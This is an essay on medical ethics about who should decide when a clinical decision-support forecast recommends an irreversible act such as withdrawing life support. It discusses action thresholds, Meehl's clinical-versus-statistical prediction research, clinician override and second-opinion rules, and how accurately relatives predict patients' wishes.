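# Who decides when a machine forecast recommends an irreversible medical act

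## The decision, the patient who cannot consent, and the forecast

Hospitals use clinical decision support systems, software that gives clinicians predictions, classifications or recommendations about a patient's care. Most medical decisions can be corrected later. A doctor who starts the wrong antibiotic on Monday can change it on Tuesday. But once a team has stopped a ventilator, removed part of a newborn's bowel or transplanted a liver into one patient and not another, nobody can undo it. In many of these cases the patient also cannot say what they want, so the final decision has to be made another way. The clinician might make it, or the people who speak for the patient, a committee or a court. A hospital might also apply a fixed rule or simply follow the software's recommendation.

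A forecast is the probability, as estimated by a statistical or machine-learning model, that a patient will have a given outcome. A recommendation is a forecast plus a rule for what to do at each probability.

### A woman on day 4

In an invented case, a 62-year-old woman's heart stopped at home and paramedics restarted it. On day 4 she is unconscious in intensive care, on a ventilator, and she left no written instructions. A decision support system uses her test results to estimate an 8% probability that she will return to independent life. It recommends withdrawing life support, without which the team expects her to die.

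Roughly 80% of patients remain comatose after doctors restart their hearts, and nearly two-thirds eventually die of the brain injury, according to a five-year cohort study, *Impact of the 2021 European Resuscitation Council-European Society of Intensive Care Medicine Guidelines*. Few of those deaths are brain death. *Part 11*, the chapter on care after cardiac arrest in the American Heart Association's 2025 guidelines, attributes most of them to withdrawal of life support after a prediction of poor recovery. It adds that relatives commonly base their decision on the odds the treating team gives them. The forecast therefore matters a great deal, whoever has formal authority to decide.

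Doctors already forecast in these cases without machine learning. Under the guidance of Resuscitation Council UK (2025), they wait until at least 72 hours after the heart restarts, rule out lingering sedation, and then look for a short list of bad signs:

- no pupil or corneal reflexes
- no response in the brain's cortex to nerve stimulation
- a "highly malignant" pattern on the EEG, the recording of the brain's electrical activity
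- a high blood level of neuron-specific enolase, a marker of brain injury
- sustained muscle jerking within the first 72 hours
- extensive injury on a brain scan

Two or more of these signs make a poor outcome "likely". A machine-learning model would replace this count with a percentage.

Day 4 satisfies the British rule but may be too early for the American Heart Association, which counts its 72 hours from when the patient is back at normal temperature and off sedatives. For a patient who has been cooled, that usually means day 5 at the earliest. If the woman in the example was cooled, American doctors would probably not yet have drawn the conclusion that the software has printed.

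### Capacity, and who decides without it

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a choice about one's own treatment. *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*, a literature review, lists four broadly agreed components: understanding the relevant information, reasoning about it, appreciating one's situation and its consequences, and communicating a choice. Most jurisdictions presume that an adult has capacity until there is evidence against it. They also tend to set stricter conditions for graver and more lasting interventions, so a patient might have the capacity to consent to a blood test but not to an amputation.

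The woman in the example clearly has none of the four abilities. Most patients without capacity are less clear-cut, and there are many of them. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that between a quarter and a third of hospitalised adults lack capacity when a key decision comes up. *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity* (Lepping, Stanly and Turner, 2015) pooled 58 studies and found that 34% of patients in medical settings lacked capacity (confidence interval 25% to 44%), as did 45% in psychiatric settings, though the difference was not statistically significant. *Mental Capacity for Medical Treatment Decisions in Medical and Surgical Hospital Inpatients* (Murphy, 2019), the first Irish study of the question, found that 27.7% of 300 patients lacked capacity.

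Hospital staff question patients' capacity less often than those figures would suggest. In *Decision-making capacity in older medical in-patients*, Gan, Riley and colleagues (2023) audited a unit for people with several illnesses at once, whose average age was about 83. They found that 140 of 892 patients (16%) needed a capacity assessment, and assessors judged capacity lacking in 61% of the 203 assessments they made. Such an audit counts only patients whose capacity someone questioned, so the 16% doesn't measure how common incapacity is. Lepping and colleagues think clinicians probably overestimate their patients' capacity, which would explain part of the gap. Most patients on a ward may also face no decision that requires an assessment.

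Incapacity often passes. Delirium, the acute confusion that illness brings on in many older patients, was the most common cause that Gan and colleagues recorded, and staff assessed 29% of the patients more than once. If a decision can wait until the delirium clears, it usually should. The woman on day 4 is in a different position, because a forecast of whether she will return to independent life is largely a forecast of whether she will ever be able to make her own decisions.

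Until then a surrogate decides for her, usually a relative or a proxy she has appointed. Surrogates use two standards: substituted judgement, which means choosing what this patient would have chosen, and best interests, which means choosing what would benefit her most. Funer and Hempeler interpret best interests as what a reasonable person would prefer in the circumstances. Ethicists rank substituted judgement above best interests. If the patient has stated a preference about the treatment, in an advance directive (a written instruction made while she had capacity) or in conversation, the surrogate should follow it. If not, the surrogate works out what she would probably have wanted from her values, her past choices and her remarks on related subjects. The surrogate turns to best interests only when there is no such evidence or the patient has never had capacity. Many patients have no directive,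 and existing directives are often too vague for the decision at hand.

The two standards can support opposite decisions on the same forecast. Suppose the woman had told her family that she wanted treatment whatever the odds. Substituted judgement then favours continuing, even if most reasonable people would stop at 8%. If she had instead said that she dreaded nothing so much as dying slowly on machines, substituted judgement would favour stopping at the same 8%.

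### Four kinds of tool

People speak of "the algorithm" in these decisions as if there were one sort. There are at least four, and each estimates something different.

Outcome forecasts, such as the 8%, estimate what will happen to the patient. Machine-learning forecasts of recovery after cardiac arrest are at the research stage. *A machine learning framework for multimodal temporal prediction of neurological outcome* (2026) presents one and lists the withdrawal of life support among the decisions that such prognosis directly informs. The Resuscitation Council UK scheme contains no machine-learning model. Elsewhere, outcome forecasts have already been used with patients, for less consequential decisions. *The PALLI-AI Framework* (Mora-Delgado, Rivas Jiménez and Lojo-Cruz, 2026) cites a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole groups of patients to use the tool or do without it. In that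 trial, AI decision support raised the rate of palliative care consultations by 44%, and readmissions within 60 and 90 days were also lower. A consultation commits nobody to anything, so the trial is not evidence about software that recommends letting someone die. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (de Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues, 2026) found that only a limited number of intensive care systems had undergone prospective evaluation or improved outcomes that matter to patients.

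A model of what other doctors would do draws on clinicians' choices instead of patients' outcomes. Its output for the woman might be "70% of intensivists would withdraw" (an invented figure). This summarizes professional opinion, which could be unanimous and wrong, although it looks like a forecast of her future. These models are at the research stage too. *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* describes one that an Amsterdam group built for decisions about continuing or withdrawing life support. *Do Treatment Choices by Artificial Intelligence Correspond to Reality?* checks another against past decisions about critically ill newborns.

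Preference predictors estimate what the patient herself would have chosen. Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed the idea in 2014. Their method would survey a large population about hypothetical treatments, identify which personal characteristics go with which answers, and use the result to guess the preference of someone who can no longer give it. A newer version would fine-tune a large language model on the patient's own emails, posts and medical records. Funer and Hempeler's review describes proposals and first feasibility studies but no predictor in routine use, and accuracy is still in dispute.

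Allocation scores rank patients who are competing for the same scarce treatment. In the United States, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), a formula based mainly on blood tests, has ordered the waiting list for livers since 2002. It uses ordinary statistics and was influencing who lives long before the current wave of AI. The woman on day 4 would be given a score of this type only if someone else needed her bed or she needed an organ.

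### How 8% turns into "withdraw"

To get from the figure 8% to a recommendation to stop, someone has to choose an action threshold, the probability at which the recommended act changes.

Doctors routinely use probability thresholds without writing them down. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives malaria and lung cancer as the two extremes. Malaria kills quickly, so a doctor may treat it even when it is not very probable. Chemotherapy is so toxic that a doctor wants to be nearly certain a suspicious spot on the lung is cancer before giving it. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer expressed these thresholds mathematically. Their 1980 paper is the usual reference, but *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* notes that the idea goes back to their 1975 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

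The derivation is short. Let p be the probability that the patient would recover if treatment went on. There are two acts and two kinds of patient, so there are four possible results, and each gets a utility, a number for how good or bad it is:

- U1: the team continues, and she is someone who recovers
- U2: the team continues, and she is someone who does not
- U3: the team stops, and she would have recovered
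- U4: the team stops, and she would not have

The expected utility of an act is the average of its results, weighted by their probabilities. In the notation of *The threshold model revisited*, adapted here from treating a disease to continuing life support:

EU(continue) = p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2

EU(stop) = p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

Now call U1 − U3 the benefit B of continuing for someone who will recover, and U4 − U2 the harm H of continuing for someone who will not. Continuing comes out ahead when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to

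p > H / (H + B)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of H to B. Suppose two patients have identical test results and the same 8% forecast, and neither is mistaken about the odds. One values recovery at 19 times the harm of a failed attempt. Her threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%, and since 8% is above it, the team should continue. The other values recovery at only four times that harm. Her threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, so the team should stop.

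The formula can also be used in reverse to find the value judgement behind a recommendation. At 8%, the two sides balance when B is 11.5 times H. Software that recommends withdrawal at that probability is therefore built on the judgement that recovery is worth less than 11.5 times the harm of trying in vain. That may be true for this woman, but the person who configured the software has never met her, and her family cannot tell from the screen that anyone made such a judgement.

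A more accurate model would only partly solve this. If better data moved her forecast to 6%, or to 15%, the two patients above would still disagree, because both figures lie between 5% and 20%. Better forecasting helps by pushing probabilities towards 0 or 100%, where fewer people's thresholds lie, and a perfect forecast would make the threshold irrelevant. Existing models are a long way from that. De Lazzaro and colleagues give scores of roughly 0.80 to over 0.90 for models that predict sepsis or acute lung failure in intensive care, with lower performance when researchers test them on new groups of patients. The score, called the AUROC, is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who goes on to have the outcome above a random patient who does not. It doesn't show where in the ranking to act. To decide that, as *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*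 explains, someone has to assign a loss to every combination of act and patient. The losses can be medical, financial or psychological, and can include whatever else the same resources might have done.

Professional bodies have taken a position on the ratio. Resuscitation Council UK wants predictions of a poor outcome to be highly specific, meaning that they should almost never be made about a patient who would have recovered, and it regards a falsely hopeful prediction as the less severe error. The American Heart Association also calls specificity the most important property of a test for poor outcome. In the terms of the formula, both treat B as much larger than H. That seems right as a default, because a falsely pessimistic prediction can end a life that might have gone well. But it fits badly with a patient who most wants to avoid weeks of intensive care followed by death or life in a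 nursing home. Mora-Delgado and colleagues ask developers to declare whether their tool leans towards comfort or intervention and to justify its thresholds on that basis.

The 8% itself also depends on a value judgement. Most studies of recovery after cardiac arrest divide patients into two groups, and the American Heart Association notes that the "favourable" group usually means people who regain independence, though some studies draw the line at regaining consciousness. On the first definition, the other 92% includes death and permanent unconsciousness, but also people who wake up and know their families but need help to wash and dress. Many patients would accept that last outcome, though some would not. For a woman who would, the chance of an outcome she considers worth having is higher than 8%, by an amount the screen does not show. The American Heart Association concedes that the studies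 behind such forecasts leave out patients' individual preferences and values.

This is presumably why Resuscitation Council UK tells teams to discuss prognosis and withdrawal separately, and to consider age, other illnesses, general organ function and the patient's preferences when discussing withdrawal. The system in the invented case has merged the two discussions into one line of text.

### What cannot be undone

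"Irreversible" covers acts that differ in ways that matter for who should decide.

Withdrawing life support is final because the patient dies, while a team that continues it can usually still stop later. When tests conflict or are inconclusive, the American Heart Association includes continued observation and repeat examination among the options. A large part of the dispute over irreversible acts is about how valuable it is to wait and re-examine the patient.

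Necrotising enterocolitis is a disease that destroys the intestines, mainly in very premature babies. When the bowel perforates, or the baby gets worse despite all available drugs and support, doctors must choose between opening the abdomen and giving comfort care only. *Do Treatment Choices by Artificial Intelligence Correspond to Reality?* reports a death rate of up to 50% around the time of surgery, and more than 57% of survivors may have lasting complications, such as too little bowel to absorb food or delayed development. Both choices are irreversible, since comfort care ends in death and an operation cannot be undone. Waiting also carries risk because the baby is already deteriorating. Substituted judgement is impossible because a newborn has never had a preference about treatment, so the decision rests on the baby's best interests as the adults involved understand them.

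Transplanting a donated organ also affects a second patient. Once surgeons have transplanted a liver, they cannot give it to the next person on the list, who may die waiting. The threshold formula above weighs harm and benefit to a single patient, but much of the harm from approving a transplant falls on that next person, who has no part in the decision and no surrogate to speak for them. Asking what the candidate would have wanted does not settle whether to transplant, since almost anyone who needs a liver would want one.

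## The case for the clinician's final say and the case for following the forecast

When software recommends withdrawing life support, a doctor still has to give the order and can refuse. An override is a clinician's decision to act against a system's recommendation, and professional bodies want clinicians to be free to make one at any time. But research that began in psychology in the 1950s suggests that when people depart from a good statistical forecast, they usually make the prediction worse.

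### The clinician's case

In *Between the monitor and the bedside* (2026), Adam Schiavi, an intensive care physician at Johns Hopkins, presents the clinician's side through a composite patient much like the woman on day 4. "Mr. L" is a 41-year-old whose daughter found him unresponsive at home. Scans showed widespread brain injury from lack of oxygen but did not settle the prognosis. Over several days his heart and lungs stabilised, but his neurological examination showed no meaningful improvement, and AI-assisted models kept estimating a low probability of meaningful recovery. The family meetings covered many probabilities but left less room for questions about who he was and what outcomes he would have accepted. His relatives began to ask whether bed availability or organ donation was a factor.

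Schiavi wants a person to remain responsible for the decision, even when it ends in tragedy and nobody made an error. He fears that clinicians will become "curators of outputs rather than authors of decisions". He doesn't claim that doctors forecast better than software, and he accepts that machines may one day surpass human judgement.

Professional bodies take a similar position. The American Medical Association's 2024 principles call for a human in the loop "capable of intervening or overriding the output of an AI model", with few exceptions (quoted in Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, 2026). The World Health Organization, in its 2021 guidance, also wants clinicians to be able to override. The American Nurses Association's 2022 position statement on AI treats AI systems as supplementing a nurse's knowledge and skill, not replacing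 them. Pozzi and colleagues complain that they leave open when a clinician should override, which seems fair. A doctor who disagrees with the 8% forecast on day 4 learns from these statements that she may act on her disagreement, but not whether she should.

A common argument for giving the doctor the final say is that the doctor has facts the model lacks. Pozzi and colleagues illustrate it with an invented case. A 75-year-old arrives at the emergency department short of breath, with a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. Untreated clots in the lung kill up to 30% of patients, but the smallest ones may not need treatment. This patient has also bled from the gut before, which makes blood thinners dangerous. The software recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor, Dr Parker, would rather give none and monitor closely, because the patient looks stable and has told her of bad experiences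 with these drugs.

Dr Parker is relying on two different kinds of fact. The patient looks stable, which is evidence about what will happen, and a model could use it if somebody entered it. The patient also fears bleeding, and because that shows what the patient wants, it could justify a different decision even if the forecast were perfect. The clinician's case is strongest for facts about what the patient wants, since better forecasting would never supply them. The woman on day 4 can't tell her doctor anything, so in her case these facts have to come from her family. For facts about what will happen, the question is who predicts better, and researchers have tested that many times.

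Doctors also object that a probability describes a group, while their duty is to one patient. The 8% describes earlier patients with results like this woman's. Defenders of statistical forecasts answer that someone forced to play Russian roulette only once would still choose a revolver with one bullet over one with five. The odds matter in a single case because there is nothing better to go on. A doctor's own sense that the woman will not wake also comes from earlier patients, but there are fewer of them and they are remembered less accurately.

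But part of the objection still holds, because a doctor who owes loyalty to one patient shouldn't let a threshold include the hospital's need for beds without telling anyone. Mr. L's family suspected something like this, and seeing a percentage on a screen could not have reassured them.

The remaining argument is that people can answer for a decision only if they controlled it. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that doctors must make their own diagnosis, because otherwise nobody could be held responsible for a mistake. In their analogy, a doctor asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees, then dies in an accident before the two can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel think the first doctor must not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for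 it.

I don't think the analogy shows that much, since the first doctor is still alive and can answer for adopting the diagnosis.

"She was right more often than I was, and I had no particular reason to think she had missed something" is an explanation that a family can examine and challenge. A doctor is answerable for a decision if she understands it, had the power to refuse it, and can give reasons for it. She can meet all three conditions while following a forecast, but she meets none of them if she signs whatever appears on the screen, regardless of the authority hospital policy gives her. The argument therefore supports giving a named person real power to refuse, but it gives little guidance on how often that person should use it.

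### The case for the forecast

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl, a University of Minnesota psychologist who also practised psychotherapy, compared two ways of combining information about a person. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines them. In the clinical method, people consider the case informally, sometimes with others, as in a case conference. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the answer.

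The comparison is of how well clinicians and equations combine information, not how well they collect it, so an equation can use a doctor's own rating of a patient's reflexes. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both methods, and in all but one the equation did at least about as well as the clinician.

Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl returned to the question in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, published in *Science* in 1989. By then there were nearly a hundred comparisons, and the statistical method equalled or beat the clinicians in almost all of them. In one of their examples, pathologists examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, rated a list of features, and judged the overall severity. The overall judgements had virtually no relationship to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the same pathologists' ratings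 of the separate features did predict survival, though modestly, so the pathologists had seen something useful in the biopsies but had combined it badly.

An equation might predict better than a clinician for ordinary reasons. It gives the same answer to the same inputs on Friday night as on Monday morning, while a doctor may be tired or still thinking about the last patient. The equation's weights come from what happened to earlier patients. Clinicians often never learn how their predictions turned out, so they have little chance to correct how they weigh each factor.

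The largest comparison is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially outperformed clinicians in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In the analysis most favourable to the formulas, they were clearly more accurate in 64 studies, clinicians were clearly more accurate in 8, and the other 64 were close to ties. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview with the person. This counts against the argument from bedside facts, because clinicians would expect an interview to reveal what an equation misses.

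Grove and Meehl call the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one. Some philosophers have since applied the same reasoning to AI. Bjerring and Busch (2021), whom Pozzi and colleagues quote, write that a doctor who honours her obligation to believe what the evidence supports "will align her medical verdict with that of the superior AI system". They see this as a problem because they think such a doctor would violate central principles of patient-centred medicine.

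It is unclear how much of this applies to the woman on day 4. Many of the results counted as "equal or superior" were ties. A tie is a good reason to prefer the formula when it saves paying a psychologist for an afternoon's work, but an intensive care unit has a doctor at the bedside anyway. The 136 studies also covered a wide range of predictions, and a result that holds on average across them could fail for recovery from brain injury. Pozzi and colleagues add that claims of AI outperforming doctors are often inflated. Trials of clinicians working with modern AI, discussed in a separate section below, are better evidence on some of these points.

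Even with those discounts, the record is too consistent to dismiss. If a hospital has checked a forecast on its own patients and found it accurate, a doctor who believes the chance is 30% rather than the forecast's 8% should be able to name the fact that accounts for the difference. Experience alone is a weak reason, because experienced clinicians were among those who predicted less accurately than the formulas.

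### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that people should sometimes override the formula. In his best-known example, an equation uses facts such as a professor's age and academic subject to predict a 90% probability that he will go to the cinema tonight. If the professor's doctor then reports that he has just broken his leg, any sensible person would abandon that prediction.

The broken leg is a good reason to override the forecast because it is easy to verify and two observers would agree about it. It is also rare, which explains why the equation leaves it out. Its effect on the outcome is so strong and well understood that nobody needs a theory of the professor's personality to see that he will stay at home.

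An equivalent for the woman on day 4 might be a blood test that shows a high level of sedative when the software's inputs record the drug as cleared. The drug is still in her blood because her kidneys have failed. Sedation can make a recovering patient look unresponsive, so the 8% no longer applies to her, and the team should disregard it until the drug has gone.

Suppose instead that a nurse thinks the woman turned towards her daughter's voice. That could be the first sign of waking or a reflex. It is a good reason to examine her again, which can be done the same day, but it is much weaker evidence than the blood test. Almost every patient has some detail of this kind, and a doctor who treated each one as grounds to override the forecast would hardly ever follow it.

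Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed studies in which clinicians saw the statistical result and were free to depart from it. The clinicians made too many exceptions, and their wrong corrections outnumbered the right ones. Dawes and his colleagues allowed that clinicians who overrode the result less often might gain an advantage, but nobody had properly studied this. The habit is easy to understand, because the particulars of a case are more vivid than a base rate, and people remember patients for whom the forecast was wrong far better than those for whom it was right.

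A hospital can deal with recurring exceptions by recording which patient feature prompted each override and checking later whether patients with that feature did better than forecast. If they did, the developers should add the feature to the model; otherwise, doctors should stop citing it.

However, when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, the number of wrong corrections is a poor measure of whether overrides are worth making. In an invented example, software recommends withdrawing life support from 100 patients, and doctors override it for 20 of them. Two of the 20 recover. The other 18 die or never regain independence, after more weeks of treatment. If the overrides are scored as predictions, the doctors were wrong 18 times and right twice.

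But 2 in 20 is 10%, which is above the 5% threshold worked out earlier for a patient who values recovery at 19 times the harm of a failed attempt. Given those values, continuing treatment for those 20 was the right policy. For the same patient, a doctor who wanted to withdraw treatment when the software recommended continuing would need to be at least 95% sure that the patient would not recover. Meehl's followers are right that clinicians see too many broken legs if the aim is to predict correctly as often as possible, but whether this is bad for the patient depends on which way the clinicians override and what the patient cares about.

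A doctor who overrides a forecast because of a broken leg has to know that the model left it out. She can check this in a short equation, but not as easily in a complex model. Pozzi and colleagues point out that the more kinds of evidence a system processes, the harder it is for a doctor to tell how much weight each received. She may lower her estimate because the patient is frail when the model has already done so, and count the frailty twice. At a minimum, the screen should list the inputs and their values so that a doctor can notice a missing or incorrect blood test.

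### Calling a second doctor

Kempt and Nagel propose a compromise, which they call the rule of disagreement. The doctor makes a diagnosis first, and then the software produces its own. The doctor has to get a second opinion from another physician only if the two diagnoses conflict.

Kempt and Nagel compare disagreeing with software to disagreeing with another doctor. Two qualified doctors with the same evidence are roughly equals, so when one learns that the other disagrees, she should become less confident. They can then exchange reasons, and one may persuade the other, or they may agree that they need another test. Kempt and Nagel argue that none of this works with software. The doctor can't persuade it, and adjusting its settings until it produced a sensible answer would defeat the purpose of having a check. She also can't dismiss a system with a good record just because she dislikes the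 result. She must then justify herself against an opinion she can neither confirm nor refute, whereas a second human gives her someone to reason with.

Kempt and Nagel hold their position even when a tool explains the model's output. One such tool, LIME, summarises which features mattered most to a prediction. They accept that this summary comes close to a reason, but they think the doctor still has to supply her own assumptions to interpret it. They count it as extra evidence, not as a colleague's argument.

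Clinicians seem unsure how much expertise to credit the software with. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study of AI tools for detecting melanoma, a few highly experienced clinicians described consulting the AI when they were still undecided after using their own judgement. Some regarded it as a more expert colleague, others as a peer or a less expert one. One GP called it "swarm intelligence". A rule that applies when clinician and software disagree at least doesn't require clinicians to decide first how expert the software is.

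Kempt and Nagel wrote about diagnosis, but Pozzi and colleagues think the rule could extend to treatment. On day 4, for example, an intensivist would write down her own view after examining the woman and before opening the software. If she would continue treatment and the software recommended withdrawal, she would call another intensivist.

The order in which the doctor and the software give their opinions matters, and Kempt and Nagel concede in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021) that a doctor might consult the software first and then build a diagnosis to match. They suggest a system that responds only after the doctor has committed to a view, along with an appeal to professional ethics. The system looks much more reliable than the appeal.

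In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) dispute the other half of the rule, under which agreement needs no further check. They argue that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement, because a doctor and a model can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. Applied consistently, the rule would then require a second doctor in every case, so the software would slow diagnosis. They see this as a possible reason to reject the rule.

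That is a serious burden for diagnosis in a busy clinic. It is a smaller one for withdrawal of life support, because these decisions are few compared with the scans a radiologist reads, and there are usually hours or days in which to find another doctor. The point about agreement is more damaging here. Suppose a pessimistic doctor and a pessimistic forecast agree about the woman on day 4. Under the rule of disagreement, the team may withdraw life support without a second opinion. If the doctor wants to continue and the software recommends stopping, the rule brings in a second doctor, even though continuing treatment leaves the decision open. The rule can therefore omit a check just before an irreversible act. A hospital that adopted it for these decisions would do better to require a second opinion before any withdrawal, whether or not the software agreed.

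Pozzi and colleagues have two more objections. Finding another doctor takes time, which matters for a clot in the lung, and the second doctor may propose a third option, leaving the first with more disagreement than before. Benbassat (2019), in *Obtaining a second opinion is a neglected source of health care inequalities*, reports that independent second opinions disagreed with the first in a substantial proportion of patients. Meehl's followers would add that both doctors can be too ready to see a patient as an exception, so their agreement against an accurate forecast proves little. It would help if the second doctor gave an opinion before hearing the first one's.

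Pozzi and colleagues themselves think people shouldn't always try to resolve a disagreement by deciding who has more authority. Disagreement can be a sign of reasonable uncertainty, and a reason to repeat a test or adjust the plan. Dr Parker, the doctor in their example, might settle on a short course of blood thinners, halfway between her own plan and the software's. They conclude that no standard protocol would suit every disagreement.

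This is good advice where a halfway option exists. There is none with a ventilator, and the closest compromise is to continue for a few more days and examine the patient again. That is often right on day 4. But the doctor who wanted to continue was already asking for that, and if the disagreement remains a week later, someone has to decide.

### From accuracy to authority

Even if the forecast is more accurate than any doctor in the hospital, someone still has to choose the threshold for acting on it, so accuracy alone doesn't establish that the hospital should follow the software.

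Rebecca Weintraub Brendel, who directs Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, accepts that AI has started to outperform physicians in some diagnosis and prognosis, and thinks better prognoses would help with patients who can't speak for themselves. But in a Harvard Gazette interview, *It's inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?*, she said that a chance of survival below 5% "alone is not enough to tell us what we ought to do". She would view the same odds differently for someone who had been violently assaulted than for someone who had fought a chronic illness for years and did not want to go through it again.

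McDougall's *Computer knows best?* (2019) showed how a treatment system can hide this step. Her example, IBM's Watson for Oncology, sorted cancer treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). The ranking reflected one value, a longer life, which the patient had not chosen. Doctors could still discuss the list with the patient afterwards, but McDougall thought the patient's values should shape the ranking from the start. She called for "value-flexible" systems, which would rank the options differently for patients with different goals.

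A system that shows only a recommendation makes even the later discussion difficult. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, software that flags suspicious scans usually shows the doctor a recommendation but not the probability or threshold behind it. A doctor who disagrees can't tell whether she disputes the odds or how much risk is acceptable, so she can't tell whether Meehl's evidence counts against her.

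Much of the dispute is easier to handle if we separate how likely an outcome is from how likely it must be to justify the act. A doctor should give considerable deference to a well-tested forecast's estimate of the probability, and depart from it only because of a rare, decisive fact that the forecast didn't take into account. But the forecast's accuracy gives it no authority over how high the probability must be before the doctor acts.

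Defenders of the software can reply that doctors have unstated thresholds too, and that these may differ, so whether a patient's treatment continues could depend on who is on duty. McDougall admits that doctors often fail to share decisions with patients, with or without a computer. A threshold in software is at least the same for every patient, and the hospital can publish it and families can object to it. Those are good reasons to prefer it to doctors' unstated thresholds, even if the number is arbitrary.

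Giving the doctor the final say doesn't remove the hidden value judgement, but that doesn't show that the software's threshold is any better. Using the same threshold for everyone is a fault if patients differ in what they value, and an error in it affects every patient at once. A doctor's threshold can change during a conversation, for instance when a daughter explains what her mother used to say about nursing homes. Software can allow for that only if its designers let someone enter a different threshold.

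Whether the clinician has the final say or the hospital follows the forecast, the hospital could ask the doctor to write down the forecast, the lowest chance of recovery at which she would continue treatment, and where that threshold came from before anyone withdraws life support. If the threshold came from the default setting or from her own view of a life worth living, the family would have grounds to challenge it, since neither is evidence of what the patient would have wanted.

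## Deciding by the patient's own values: relatives and preference predictors

One position in medical ethics is that the decision still belongs to the woman on day 4, even if neither the software's default setting nor the doctor's own view can show what she would have wanted. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) describes this view, in which only the patient or someone speaking for her can judge whether treatment is worth having, because that depends on her own goals. Her doctor may have other goals for her, but that is no reason to put the doctor's first. The hospital still has to establish, as a matter of fact, what she would have chosen, and decide who can best answer that question.

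Her family usually judges what she would want, since her daughter has known her for decades and the intensivist met her four days ago. Preference predictors are an alternative, and the argument for them begins with how often relatives misjudge a patient's wishes.

### How often relatives are right

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarise their systematic review from a year earlier, which is still the standard evidence on how accurately surrogates predict patients' choices. In the 16 studies they found, researchers asked patients whether they would want a ventilator or resuscitation if they could no longer decide for themselves, for example in a coma after a major stroke. Separately, they asked each patient's surrogate to predict the patient's answer. The studies put 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs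 of patients and surrogates, and over 90% of the scenarios concerned treatment needed to save or sustain life. Across 19,526 paired answers, surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

Surrogates chosen by patients predicted the patients' treatment preferences no more accurately than the next of kin whom state law would appoint. Talking about treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy either. In several studies doctors predicted even less accurately than relatives, which weakens the case for giving doctors the decision because relatives are unreliable.

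Later work gives similar figures. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies that used dementia scenarios, found agreement ranging from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. But some of its studies suggest that conversation helps. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, prior discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy. In a 1997 study, surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss her values with a researcher predicted better than those who hadn't. *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, gives a less favorable reading of the literature, in which earlier conversations mostly make surrogates less likely to answer "I don't know". Perhaps a recent, specific conversation helps where a vague one years ago does not, but these studies aren't enough to tell.

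Prince and colleagues make two harsher claims. They write that surrogates misidentify the patient's preference in a third to a half of cases, and later that surrogates are "no more reliable than chance". They cite three studies for the first claim and no source for the second. The figure of a third comes from the review by Shalowitz and colleagues. The figure of a half seems to come from a study by Ciroldi and colleagues, which asked relatives whether a patient would agree to take part in critical care research. In *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) describe what appears to be the same study more precisely, saying that relatives were right about research participation in a little over half of cases.

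Relatives are wrong about treatment choices roughly a third of the time. A coin flip would be wrong half the time, but that is too weak a comparison. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, researchers presented 200 pairs of patients and relatives with four hypothetical stroke scenarios, and relatives matched the patient's answer 76.5% of the time overall. In the first scenario, the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and relatives were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who answered "yes" for everybody would have been right 97.5% of the time.

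Statisticians correct for this with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when two sets of answers agree only as often as they would if paired at random. Kappa was 0.18 in the first scenario and −0.02 in the last, which asked whether the patient would join a particular kind of clinical trial. Relatives predicted that answer correctly about half the time.

So the claim about chance is false of treatment in general, though roughly true of some questions about joining research. A weaker version does apply to treatment: a relative can score well and still know little about this patient beyond what most people would want.

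Relatives seem to err partly because of their own preferences. The surrogates in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside, and some of their errors may reflect a different attitude to risk. In the threshold formula, a husband who would himself accept very long odds may report a threshold of 5% for a wife whose own was 20%. Prince and colleagues add that families often press for longer treatment because they expect too much of it, have religious reasons, or would feel guilty about stopping.

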